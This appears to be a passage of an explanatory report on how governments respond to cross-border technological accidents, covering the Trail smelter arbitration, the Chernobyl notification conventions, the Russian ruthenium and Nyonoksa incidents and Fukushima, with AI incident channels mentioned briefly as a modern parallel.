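# Do states treat foreign technological accidents as shared risks or as occasions for blame?

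## What it means to share a risk or to assign blame

When a reactor, a chemical plant, a laboratory or a piece of software fails in one country and causes damage in another, the governments on both sides can treat the accident as a danger they share and look for ways to prevent the next one. They can also treat it as one state's fault and respond with accusations, trade bans or lawsuits. Diplomats have faced this choice over fumes, fallout and germs, and now face it over artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026).

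One Soviet accident led to blame and another, seven years later, to cooperation on a shared risk. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials attributed the deaths to tainted meat, the United States accused Moscow of breaking the treaty that bans biological weapons, and five years later the two governments had not agreed on any measure to prevent a repeat. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Governments concluded two treaties that year, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on mutual assistance. The accidents also differed in many other ways. For example, foreign instruments could detect the fallout from Chernobyl, but nobody abroad could sample the air over Sverdlovsk.

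### Accidents, attacks and weapons that spread

A cross-border accident is an unintended failure of a technology in one state that harms, or could plausibly harm, people or systems in another. A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a near-collision between two warships. A joint safety measure is a treaty, standard, inspection scheme, warning channel or shared investigation that two or more states adopt after an accident to reduce future risk. Recrimination means public accusations, sanctions, trade bans, lawsuits or suspended contacts that target the state where the accident began.

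The first definition depends on the word "unintended", so it excludes deliberate attacks, however much harm they do. Weapons that spread further than their makers planned are harder to classify. The usual example is NotPetya, a destructive computer program that hit Ukraine in June 2017 and then paralysed companies around the world. Whoever released it did so deliberately but may not have intended most of the damage. Such side effects need a separate category because the states involved have different incentives. The injured state can complain of a hostile act, and the state that released the weapon cannot report the spread without admitting to the attack.

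Weapons can also have ordinary accidents. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body of jurists that drafts rules for states to consider, used the example of a stockpile to distinguish the risk of accident from the risk of war. Storing weapons does not by itself lead to their use in war, since someone must first decide to use them, but stored explosives can go off on their own. By this reasoning, the Sverdlovsk leak was an accident even though the laboratory worked for the military. It could also be evidence of a treaty violation, which is one reason the argument over it was so heated.

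### Two scales, four outcomes

Blame and joint safety measures vary separately, because a state can sue its neighbour and send engineers to work alongside the neighbour's engineers in the same year. There are therefore four possible outcomes: blame alone, joint measures alone, both, or neither. Placing government responses on a single scale from cooperation to blame would misplace many cases.

| | Little recrimination | Strong recrimination |
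|---|---|---|
| **Joint safety measures follow** | Cooperation only | Both |
| **No joint safety measures follow** | Neither | Blame only |

Accidents that states treat neither as shared risks nor as occasions for blame are the most likely to escape notice. When no government complains and no treaty follows, historians have little to find, so any collection of well-known cases will probably contain too few of these accidents.

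Five questions make very different accidents comparable:

- How fast did the news come out, and from whom: the government concerned, another state's instruments, a company or the press?
- Did the governments come to agree on the cause?
- What accusations and penalties followed?
- Which joint safety measures did states adopt within about five years?
- Did anyone use those measures later?

The second question concerns attribution, which means establishing which actor or cause produced an event, to a standard that others accept. The five-year limit is a judgement call. Without a limit, almost any later treaty could count as a response to almost any accident, but a strict limit also excludes successes that take longer. The last question is there because signing an agreement takes little effort, and a warning channel doesn't reduce risk if nobody uses it in the next emergency.

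### The no-harm rule

The legal starting point is a dispute over smoke from a Canadian company's zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. In the early twentieth century, its sulphur dioxide fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. The United States complained to Canada, and a joint commission investigated and reported in February 1931. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) records that in a convention of April 1935, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for all damage before 1932, and both governments referred the remaining questions to a tribunal of three jurists, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian.

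In 1938 the tribunal awarded a further $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. The arbitrators thought they had too little data to decide how the smelter should operate in future, so they ordered a trial period. Two scientists, one from each government's side, spent the growing seasons up to 1940 measuring how weather carried the gas, using balloons, aircraft flights and recorders in both countries. The smelter had to follow their instructions. In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal found no new damage since October 1937 but imposed permanent controls because damage might return without them.

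That decision, published by the United Nations, contains the no-harm rule. The tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. It held Canada responsible for the smelter although a private company ran it. The arbitrators knew of no earlier international case on air pollution, so they borrowed from disputes between American states, and took the demanding standard of proof from those disputes too.

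Trail belongs in the "both" box of the table. The United States pressed a formal claim and collected money, and the two governments also shared an investigation and a lasting control scheme. But the final scheme came ten years after the commission's report, so a strict five-year count would miss it. The case was also unusually easy, because Canada had accepted responsibility in the convention and did not dispute the principle, and the fumes came out steadily, which gave the scientists time to measure them. Xue's *Transboundary Damage in International Law* (2003) treats air pollution as non-accidental damage and deals with reactors, oil tankers and space objects separately. The rule that lawyers now apply to sudden accidents therefore came from a case of steady pollution.

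Later decisions widened the no-harm rule. Van Dyke (2006), in *Liability and Compensation for Harm Caused by Nuclear Activities*, traces this development through the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew of the danger and gave no warning. At a conference in Stockholm in 1972, states adopted a general version of the rule for the environment, and in 1996 the court declared the obligation part of international law.

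### Responsibility, liability and the duty to notify

Lawyers distinguish responsibility from liability, two ideas that everyday talk about blame treats as one. A state bears responsibility when it breaks an international obligation. Liability, as the commission used the word, is about who should bear the loss when a lawful activity, such as running a nuclear power station, hurts people abroad even though the state took proper care.

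The International Law Commission put liability on its agenda in 1978 because its rules on wrongful acts did not cover careful conduct that still injured a neighbour. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the work from 1997 to 2006, describes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* how it stalled. His predecessor, Julio Barbosa, at first relied on strict liability for states, meaning liability without proof of fault. Opponents objected that the activities were lawful. Developing countries raised the gas disaster in Bhopal, India, at a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide, and asked how a host government could answer for risks it had no means of knowing about. In 1992 the commission split the subject in two. It adopted articles on prevention in 2001 and principles on sharing losses in 2006.

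The case for a stricter rule never disappeared. Handl (1980), in *State Liability for Accidental Transnational Environmental Damage by Private Persons*, discussed a direct duty on the state to compensate foreigners harmed by risks it had authorised a company to create. Xue writes that some lawyers wanted strict liability as a general principle of international law, but that state practice after Chernobyl did not support it. Most governments are potential defendants as well as potential victims, which probably explains much of their caution.

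Van Dyke sides with a more basic objection, that the whole distinction is confused. A state can commit a wrongful act in the course of a lawful business, as when a smelter that is itself lawful pours fumes over the border. He points out that Canada's responsibility in the Trail case involved no wrongful intent, only a breach of its duty to its neighbour. If he is right, a government can accept legal responsibility without admitting to malice or even bad faith, though a government under attack in the foreign press may not see it that way.

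Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. The risks covered range from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disaster. The standard is due diligence, which requires a state to make its best efforts but not to guarantee success. The commission's example is the 1986 fire at the Swiss chemical firm Sandoz, which poisoned the Rhine. The Swiss government afterwards acknowledged that it had regulated the industry too loosely.

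Article 17 requires the state where an emergency begins to notify other states that may be affected "without delay", which the commission took to mean immediately upon learning of it, and to pass on all the relevant information it has. Article 14 lets a state withhold industrial secrets and data vital to its national security, provided that it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as the circumstances allow, such as a general description of the danger. This leaves plenty to share about an accident at a chemical works, but the exception could cover most of what a worried neighbour would want to know about one at a military laboratory or a company with a valuable AI model.

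The articles have two other gaps that matter for newer technologies. They apply only to harm through "physical consequences", a phrase the commission chose to exclude damage from monetary or economic policy. A faulty program that shuts down a foreign hospital does harm people, but the commission also required the activity itself to have a physical quality, and lawyers could dispute whether running a program does. It is also doubtful that article 17 obliges a state to report a near-miss once the danger has passed. The articles are not a binding treaty. The General Assembly took note of them, and the International Law Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty that grew out of them.

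### Why governments hide, tell, accuse or keep quiet

The law is loose enough that states' motives can strongly influence how they act. The best evidence on those motives comes from disease outbreaks, which governments have long had to report to the World Health Organization (WHO). Outbreaks are usually not technological accidents, so the findings are only hypotheses when applied to such accidents.

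Trade is the obvious motive for concealment. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, describes a commitment problem in which states that discover an outbreak have reason to hide it, because other states cannot credibly promise not to impose excessive trade and travel barriers once they know. The losses can be large. Hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the 2003 SARS epidemic, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, though official travel restrictions were only one of the likely reasons.

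*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani 2014) examines how the expected response to an outbreak affects whether countries report it, using meningitis reports from 54 African countries across two policy changes. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, so countries that reported cases could expect trouble for their travellers. Under these rules, about 5% more of the countries stopped reporting each year. Reporting fell most outside the region where meningitis is common, in countries where others might believe that no reports meant no cases. From 1996, a new international scheme sent subsidised vaccine to countries that reported an epidemic, and about 6% more began reporting each year.

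The evidence that rewards increase reporting is stronger than the evidence that penalties reduce it. With measles reports as a comparison, the drop in reporting under the Saudi rules became statistically weak, while the later rise held up. WHO also standardised its reporting methods in the same years, which may explain part of that rise. Still, the study suggests a pattern to look for in technological accidents, in which governments hide more when they expect punishment and think they can get away with it, and disclose more when disclosure brings help.

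Domestic politics can discourage disclosure well below the national level. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 field epidemiologists, and 43% of them rated fear of punishment or blame as having a high impact on whether staff report an outbreak. One recalled a cholera outbreak that a municipality would not declare because it depended on tourism. The sample is small and the respondents volunteered, but it is plausible that a national government may learn of an accident late because its own officials hid it. Domestic politics can also push a government to make accusations, because an angry public wants someone to answer for the damage and a foreign culprit is convenient. If this motive is strong, accusations should follow public pressure more closely than evidence about the cause.

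Rivalry between states should make blame more likely, since an adversary's accident is an opportunity to embarrass it and its explanations are easy to disbelieve. If so, similar accidents should provoke a harsher response between rivals than between other states. The opposite is also plausible, because rivals with dangerous weapons have the most to lose from a misunderstanding and so the most reason to build a warning channel.

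A government that fears for its own industry should tend to stay silent about a foreign accident or limit itself to quiet technical work. The Trail tribunal cited a case in which Missouri sued Illinois over sewage in the Mississippi. The Supreme Court refused to intervene, partly because Missouri dumped sewage in the river too. A government with forty reactors may be just as reluctant to accuse a neighbour of wrongdoing over a reactor accident. Or it may insist that the foreign design is uniquely bad, to reassure people who live near its own reactors. So the hypothesis makes a clear prediction only where the two countries use much the same technology.

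A government may be slow to warn its neighbours without any motive for delay, because it does not yet know what has happened. Talwar and colleagues' respondents rated a shortage of staff as a serious obstacle more often than any other, at 50%. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) tested inability against unwillingness using data on outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, and found that unwillingness also plays a part in late reports. For any single accident, the two can be told apart, if at all, by how long officials waited to tell anyone after they knew.

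## Chernobyl, 1986

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made its first public statement at about 9 p.m. on Monday, nearly 68 hours later. For part of that time the leaders in Moscow did not know how serious the accident was, because managers at the plant had reported that the reactor was intact. But a government commission arrived on Saturday evening, and on Sunday afternoon buses carried some 49,000 people out of Pripyat, the town beside the plant. By then the authorities plainly knew that the accident was serious, yet they waited more than another day to tell any other country.

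*The Chernobyl Accident* (Malone, 1987) describes how the accident began with a test of how long the plant would go on producing electricity after a power cut. Technicians lowered the reactor's power and switched off its emergency cooling. Xenon gas built up and made the core unstable. To keep going, the technicians pulled out nearly all the control rods, which restrain the nuclear reaction, and bypassed the system that would have shut the reactor down. When they started the test, heat and steam surged within seconds, and explosions blew the roof off the building. The reactor had no containment structure, the sealed shell around most Western reactors, so its burning graphite sent radioactive smoke into the open air.

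Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow disclosed the accident. On Monday morning, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm, set off a radiation alarm. The Swedes checked their own plant, then found high readings across the country. Moscow admitted the accident only after Swedish pressure, according to The Option Space, a blog that studied Chernobyl as a possible precedent for AI accidents. In a few sentences, Moscow announced that an accident had damaged a reactor, that the victims were receiving help, and that a commission was at work.

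### Three weeks of accusation

Reporters could not get near the plant, so news outlets published rumours. On 29 April the American news agency UPI quoted a Kiev resident who put the dead at 2,000, and on 2 May the New York Post reported a mass grave with 15,000 bodies. The Soviet figure was two, but people did not believe it because the government had hidden the accident for almost three days. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, told Congress that the figure was preposterous. It was roughly right for that date, since most of the early victims died of radiation sickness over the following weeks. Malone reports that the Soviet count had reached 28 by the end of July, which leaves out any later cancers.

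In May the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, suspended imports of fresh food from Eastern Europe. Poland alone lost about a million dollars that month. The ban is doubtful evidence of blame, because it applied to countries that had suffered the fallout as well as to the Soviet Union. At the end of the month the Community replaced the ban with limits on radioactive caesium in imported food.

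On 5 May, at their meeting in Tokyo, the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a statement on the accident. They offered sympathy and help. They also declared that every country owes its neighbours prompt and complete information about nuclear accidents, said that the Soviet Union had not provided it, and called for a treaty on the subject as soon as possible.

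Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May, eighteen days after the explosion. He told television viewers that nine people had died and 299 were in hospital. He accused NATO governments and their press, especially the American ones, of running an anti-Soviet campaign built on lies. He also complained that the United States had been slow to inform the world about its own reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. He then proposed a system of prompt warning about nuclear accidents, a special conference in Vienna and a larger role for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear power.

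Within nine days, the G7 and Gorbachev had each proposed much the same treaty, both in hostile statements. Neither side had to give in to get it, and Gorbachev could present the warning system as a Soviet idea. This probably did a lot to end the quarrel, which would have been harder to end if the G7 had paired its complaint with sanctions.

### Why the treaties came so fast

That summer, officials from 62 states took about a month to negotiate conventions on early notification of accidents and on emergency assistance. The IAEA's member states adopted both at a special session from 24 to 26 September. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October, six months after the accident, and the assistance convention followed in February 1987.

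The Option Space gives most of the credit to the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference that the West had called, and the agency's staff understood reactors and could draft treaties. Hans Blix, the director general, visited the Soviet Union in early May, before Gorbachev's speech. But the IAEA had existed since 1957, and its members had given up on a draft agreement on emergency assistance in the 1960s. The agency allowed governments to move quickly once the accident had made them want a treaty.

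Governments also had existing guidelines to work from. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) describes two sets of voluntary guidelines that the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985, one on mutual assistance and one on reporting releases that cross borders. IAEA staff turned both into draft treaties for the summer talks of 1986. The same volume says governments also wanted to rebuild public confidence in nuclear power. States with their own reactors had strong reason to keep Chernobyl from discrediting the whole industry, and a treaty was a way to reassure their voters.

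From 25 to 29 August, a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov gave several hundred foreign experts in Vienna a long and unexpectedly detailed account of the accident. This was the best-known act of Soviet openness, but it does not explain the content of the conventions, because negotiators had already finished drafting them. The account may have made it easier for governments to adopt the conventions in September, and it certainly changed the mood among engineers.

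The Soviet account was also incomplete. Legasov's delegation mostly blamed the operators, and the IAEA's safety advisers broadly accepted that. In 1992 the advisers revised their view to give much more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly speed up the reaction as they entered the core. Soviet specialists had observed this effect at another plant in 1983. The mistaken emphasis on the operators did not delay the conventions, because a duty to warn other states requires agreement on where a release came from but not on why it happened. It did matter for safety, because reactors of the same type were running elsewhere in the Soviet Union.

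### What the notification convention requires

The treaty has seventeen short articles, which anyone can read in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The duty to notify arises when three things are true:

- The accident involves a facility or activity on the treaty's list, which begins with "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and goes on to fuel plants, waste sites, transport and certain uses of radioactive isotopes.
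- Radioactive material escapes or is likely to.
- The release has crossed or may cross a border, and could be "of radiological safety significance for another State".

The state must then notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must follow up with what it knows about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, its own measurements and the protective steps it has taken. It must answer further questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, and keep a contact point open at all hours.

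The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including Russia, the United States, China and four international organisations. The treaty gives no one the power to inspect a suspected accident and sets no penalty for failing to report one. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both. Uzbekistan did so in 2025, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a Dutch government record. The treaty also does not protect a state that reports. Other governments may use the information without restriction unless the sender marked it as confidential, so they could presumably cite it in a claim for damages.

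Norbert Pelzer, a German nuclear lawyer, makes the most damaging criticism in the 2006 volume. In his reading, the convention lets the state where an accident happens decide whether the release matters to other countries. In 1986 the Soviet Union maintained that nothing harmful had crossed its borders. Had the convention already been in force, Pelzer thinks, Moscow would probably have stayed silent and would have been within its rights. The convention therefore binds "the willing only", states that would have warned their neighbours anyway.

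The second half of this claim is slightly overstated. The article's standard is whether a release "could be" significant abroad, and a court could find that a government had applied it in bad faith. But no outside body applies the standard while the cloud is still moving, so Pelzer is right about the days that matter most. He still regards the convention as an improvement. Before 1986 an injured state could appeal only to vague principles such as good neighbourliness. Since then many pairs of neighbouring states have signed more exact agreements, which the convention encourages.

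The list of facilities and activities omits nuclear weapons, so a fire in a bomber carrying a warhead or a leak from a weapons test creates no duty to notify. Under article 3 states "may" report such accidents, and in 1986 the five recognised nuclear powers promised to do so voluntarily. The duty does cover military reactors, because "wherever located" includes reactors on submarines.

The companion treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), is weaker still. A state in trouble may ask for help, and any state it asks must promptly say whether it can provide it. The IAEA's draft would have obliged governments to use their "best endeavours" to help. Blix described that wording as "a bona fide obligation – but it does not go very far", and the negotiators removed it.

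### Three Mile Island and the nuclear operators

The guidelines that became the drafts of 1986 go back to the accident Gorbachev had complained about. On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and operator errors melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radioactivity escaped, so for other countries it was a near-miss. The Option Space says that foreign governments gathered information but did not push for new agreements. However, the IAEA's records show that the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States itself jointly asked the agency to start work on a convention about nuclear safety and emergency help. Its members decided that a treaty would take too long and settled for advisory texts. The agency also set up teams that review a plant's safety when a government invites them (1982) and a system for sharing incident reports (1983). All of these measures were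 voluntary, but no government penalised the United States, so Three Mile Island is a case of cooperation without recrimination.

American power companies reacted more strongly, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. It sets standards and sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect its members' plants. Executives see how their plants compare with others, and poor performers face pressure from companies that know an accident at one plant would hurt them all. After Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War copied the idea by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

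In a WANO peer review, engineers from other countries spend a few weeks at a plant, compare it with good practice and give their findings to the operator. The public does not see the report, and foreign governments usually don't either. This confidentiality lets operators be frank, and a Soviet plant manager could hardly have let Western engineers in without it. Strictly, WANO is not a joint safety measure as this report uses the term, because companies adopted it rather than states, although states owned many of those companies. The secrecy also makes it very hard for outsiders to judge whether the reviews work. Tokyo Electric Power Company had been a member for years when its reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011.

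Governments took until 1994 to agree on rules for the safety of nuclear plants themselves. Pelzer attributes the delay to pride and sovereignty, since a nuclear programme supplies a country's electricity and demonstrates its engineering, and states did not want foreigners to license it. Even after Chernobyl, talks began only after a German proposal at the start of the 1990s. The resulting Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil power plants on land. It requires each party to have a legal framework and a regulator, assess the safety of its plants and plan for emergencies.

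Governments enforce the Convention on Nuclear Safety through peer review. At least every three years, each government must write a report on how it meets its obligations, send it to the others and attend a meeting where they question it. The 2006 volume calls this an "incentive convention" because it relies on shared interest and embarrassment instead of sanctions. Pelzer quotes the objection that birds of a feather flock together, meaning that governments may go easy on each other, but answers that the review groups mix countries with and without nuclear power, so a government may have to defend its reactors to states that want none. Attendance roughly tripled between the first meeting in 1999 and the second in 2002, and many governments began to publish reports that they could have kept confidential. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined.

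At the 2005 review meeting, the parties concluded that every state in attendance was complying. Japan was a party, and the 2011 Fukushima accident showed that its regulators had badly underestimated the danger of a tsunami there. Peer review among governments gets countries to talk and spreads good practice, but a review that clears everyone is unlikely to identify a plant that is about to fail. Governments still kept the model after Fukushima, and Burns (2012), in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, defends their modest response, which included more peer review, as pragmatic.

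### Why nobody made Moscow pay

The losses outside the Soviet Union were large. In the early estimates Malone collected, Italian farmers said they were losing $3.3 million a day, and the West German government thought its damage might run into billions of dollars. She also lists the threats of legal action. The European Parliament called on the Soviet Union to compensate farmers, the US state of Oregon announced that it would bill Moscow $73,000 for radiation tests, and an Italian farmer sued for $730.

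No government followed through with a formal claim, and their reasons were mostly self-interested. Britain's agriculture minister admitted to hesitating because Scandinavian countries might use the precedent to claim for acid rain from British power stations. Swedish officials studied a lawsuit but thought they were unlikely to be able to bring one. The Soviet Union had joined none of the treaties on nuclear liability, which in any case direct claims to a plant's operator. *Who Pays?* (Suttenberg 2016) considers an easier case, an imagined accident at a French reactor that contaminates Germany, and concludes that even there Germany should win a claim against France but would probably need years of complicated litigation.

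Claims against the Soviet Union would also have been hard to prove. Much of the loss came from bans and warnings, and the Soviet Union could have argued that nervous governments had caused that loss themselves. West Germany came closest to pursuing a claim. It demanded payment in May 1986 because its own law obliged it to compensate its farmers.

This restraint plausibly helped cooperation. Legasov's delegation admitted in August that Soviet operators had broken their own safety rules, which would have been much riskier with a dozen lawsuits pending. Negotiators could also leave compensation out of the conventions, which is one reason they needed only a month. However, the conventions were adopted while governments were still threatening claims, and in the Trail smelter case Canada paid the United States and worked with it on controls at the same time. The safest reading is that the absence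 of claims removed an obstacle, and that cooperation might have survived a modest claim but probably not a demand for billions.

The restraint weakened the legal position of later victims. Xue says that practice after Chernobyl did not support strict liability for states, and a good part of that practice is these governments' decision to claim nothing. Farmers turned to their own governments for compensation. Money eventually went toward the accident site, not away from it, when more than forty donor governments paid for most of the steel arch that engineers slid over the ruined reactor in 2016. By then Ukraine was independent, and the donors had decided that making the reactor safe mattered more to them than settling claims for the damage.

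### Ruthenium-106 and Nyonoksa

Two later events in Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations, put the notification convention under strain.

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission, at levels far too low to harm anyone there. The IAEA asked governments what they knew, and none acknowledged a release. In November the French radiation safety institute, IRSN, used weather data to trace the source to an area between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service then published readings from the southern Urals, close to the Mayak plant, which reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. One was almost a thousand times the previous month's level. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, denied that Mayak was responsible, and a Russian commission suggested that a satellite had burned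 up in the atmosphere. The IAEA knew of no satellite that matched this explanation. A Russian institute invited foreign scientists to help investigate, but the group met in 2018 without agreeing on a source. In 2019 a large team led by Olivier Masson of IRSN pooled more than 1,300 measurements and concluded that the release had come from the southern Urals, most probably from Mayak. Russia has not accepted this conclusion.

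In 1998 a steelworks near Algeciras, Spain, melted a caesium source that had got into its scrap metal, and instruments in France, Switzerland and Italy detected the cloud. The Spanish authorities identified the plant within about two weeks. The treaty and the quality of the instruments were much the same as in the Mayak case, but Spain's was an embarrassing industrial accident, while Mayak was built to make plutonium for Soviet bombs and Russia still treats it as a sensitive site.

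Russia may not have broken the convention in 2017. If the ruthenium was harmless by the time it reached other countries, the release was arguably not of "radiological safety significance" to them, and Russia had no duty to notify. Pelzer had described this gap eleven years earlier. No government penalized Russia, and no new joint safety measure followed, so the ruthenium cloud is one of the accidents that states treat neither as a shared risk nor as an occasion for blame.

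The explosion at Nyonoksa, a naval test range on the White Sea, was more secret and more deadly. On 8 August 2019 it killed at least five Rosatom specialists. The defence ministry said that a liquid-fuelled rocket engine had exploded and that radiation was normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk had reported a brief rise in radiation on its website, then deleted the notice. Two days later Rosatom acknowledged that the test had involved an "isotope power source". Over the following days several Russian stations in the network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data, and Moscow replied that sharing the data was voluntary. American officials said that the accident involved a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and in October one of them told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while a crew was recovering a missile from the seabed.

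The label mattered legally because the convention covers any reactor, including one on a missile, but covers isotope power sources only on space objects, and other isotopes only for agricultural, industrial, medical and related scientific purposes. If Rosatom's description was accurate, the accident was probably outside the treaty. Whatever the device was, no one showed that a significant amount of radiation had left Russia, so Moscow could again maintain that it owed nobody a warning.

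No public count shows how often governments have formally invoked the notification convention. States send their messages through a restricted IAEA platform, and the agency's published figures cover a broader set of events. The IAEA's *Annual Report 2019* records 245 events for that year, but these include matters that the agency learned about from earthquake alerts and the press. Formal notifications of the kind the treaty was written for must be few, because hardly any accident since 1986 has sent a dangerous release across a border. Even Fukushima is not a clear example of the convention being used. *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*, an AFP story from 2011, reports that IAEA experts criticised Japan for never implementing the agency's convention on nuclear emergencies.

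The systems built around the two conventions are used much more than the formal duty. IAEA teams went on 22 assistance missions between 2005 and 2019, according to the same chart. The usual emergency is much smaller than a reactor fire, for example when a worker has handled a radioactive source from a factory or a hospital. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and its troops occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the agency has relied on the conventions to help Ukraine and keep other governments informed. Rafael Grossi, the director general, said that year that the framework was "being tested like never before" (IAEA, *Experts Assess Implementation of International Conventions on Nuclear Emergency Response*). The negotiators of 1986 had planned for accidents, but the contact points and round-the-clock emergency centre that grew out of their work were already in place when the war began.

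## Fukushima and the release of its treated water, 2011 to 2026

In 2011 three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, and other governments mostly treated the accident as a shared safety problem. In 2023 Japan began releasing treated water from the plant into the sea. The release exposed people in other countries to far less radiation than the meltdowns had, but China responded by banning all Japanese seafood.

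On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. A tsunami with waves of up to 15 metres then flooded all but one of the plant's diesel generators. The first reactor lost adequate cooling within hours, the third within 36 hours and the second within 71, according to Burns. Fuel melted in all three, and hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded. Japan gradually widened its evacuation orders from three to as many as thirty kilometres around the plant, while the United States advised its own citizens to leave the area within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of it.

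Foreign governments criticised Japan only mildly. Nobody disputed that a natural disaster had set off the accident, and the wind carried most of the fallout over the Pacific. The reactors were also an American design, from General Electric, and several countries were running similar ones, so their governments had little to gain from calling the technology reckless. South Korea did object, however, that it had received no warning in April 2011 when the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), pumped about 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea to make room for more heavily contaminated water. More than fifty countries and regions also restricted Japanese food, some for over a decade.

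### A voluntary plan and a failed amendment

In June 2011 Yukiya Amano, the Japanese diplomat who then led the IAEA, proposed that the agency check about one in ten reactors, chosen at random, over three years. The action plan that member states endorsed in September omitted these checks, had no legal force, and let governments decide whether to invite review teams. Burns defended this modest response, arguing that the accident showed a need to apply the principles of nuclear safety more vigilantly, not a gap in the principles themselves.

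Switzerland thought the principles needed strengthening, and in December 2013 it proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the 1994 treaty that relies on peer review. The amendment, reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), would have required those who design and build nuclear plants to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the site for a long time. Under its final sentence, "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants", so the owners of the hundreds of reactors already running might have had to pay for major alterations.

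In spring 2014 a two-thirds majority voted to hold a conference on the amendment. The parties then chose to proceed by consensus, which allowed a few opponents to block it. Diplomats told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Swissinfo, that American and Russian envoys were both trying to derail the amendment, even though the crisis in Ukraine had brought relations between their countries to a post-Cold War low. Each country had a commercial reason to object, since the United States generated more nuclear power than any other country and Russia exported the most reactors.

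The opponents also had substantive arguments. According to *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015), they said the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the talks and later succeeded Amano as head of the IAEA, warned of a "two tiered" regime, since an amendment would bind only the states that ratified it.

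On 9 February 2015 the parties dropped the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration, which is not legally binding, keeps nearly all of the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing plants, governments promised regular safety assessments and any improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". They also agreed to report on their progress at the treaty's review meetings.

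Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, called the outcome a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety worldwide in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that without the support of the major nuclear countries, the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". The second account is closer to the truth for old reactors. Their owners can still argue that a costly improvement isn't practicable, and if the national regulator agrees, the worst consequence abroad is awkward questions from other governments.

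### What is in the water

The melted fuel still needs cooling water, and groundwater and rain seep into the wrecked buildings. All this water becomes radioactive. TEPCO passes it through the Advanced Liquid Processing System (ALPS), a chain of filters and chemical reactions that removes 62 radioactive substances. ALPS cannot remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because water made with tritium behaves almost exactly like ordinary water. According to the IAEA's *Fukushima Daiichi ALPS Treated Water Discharge*, about 1,000 tanks held 1.3 million cubic metres of treated water by June 2022, and TEPCO was running out of space.

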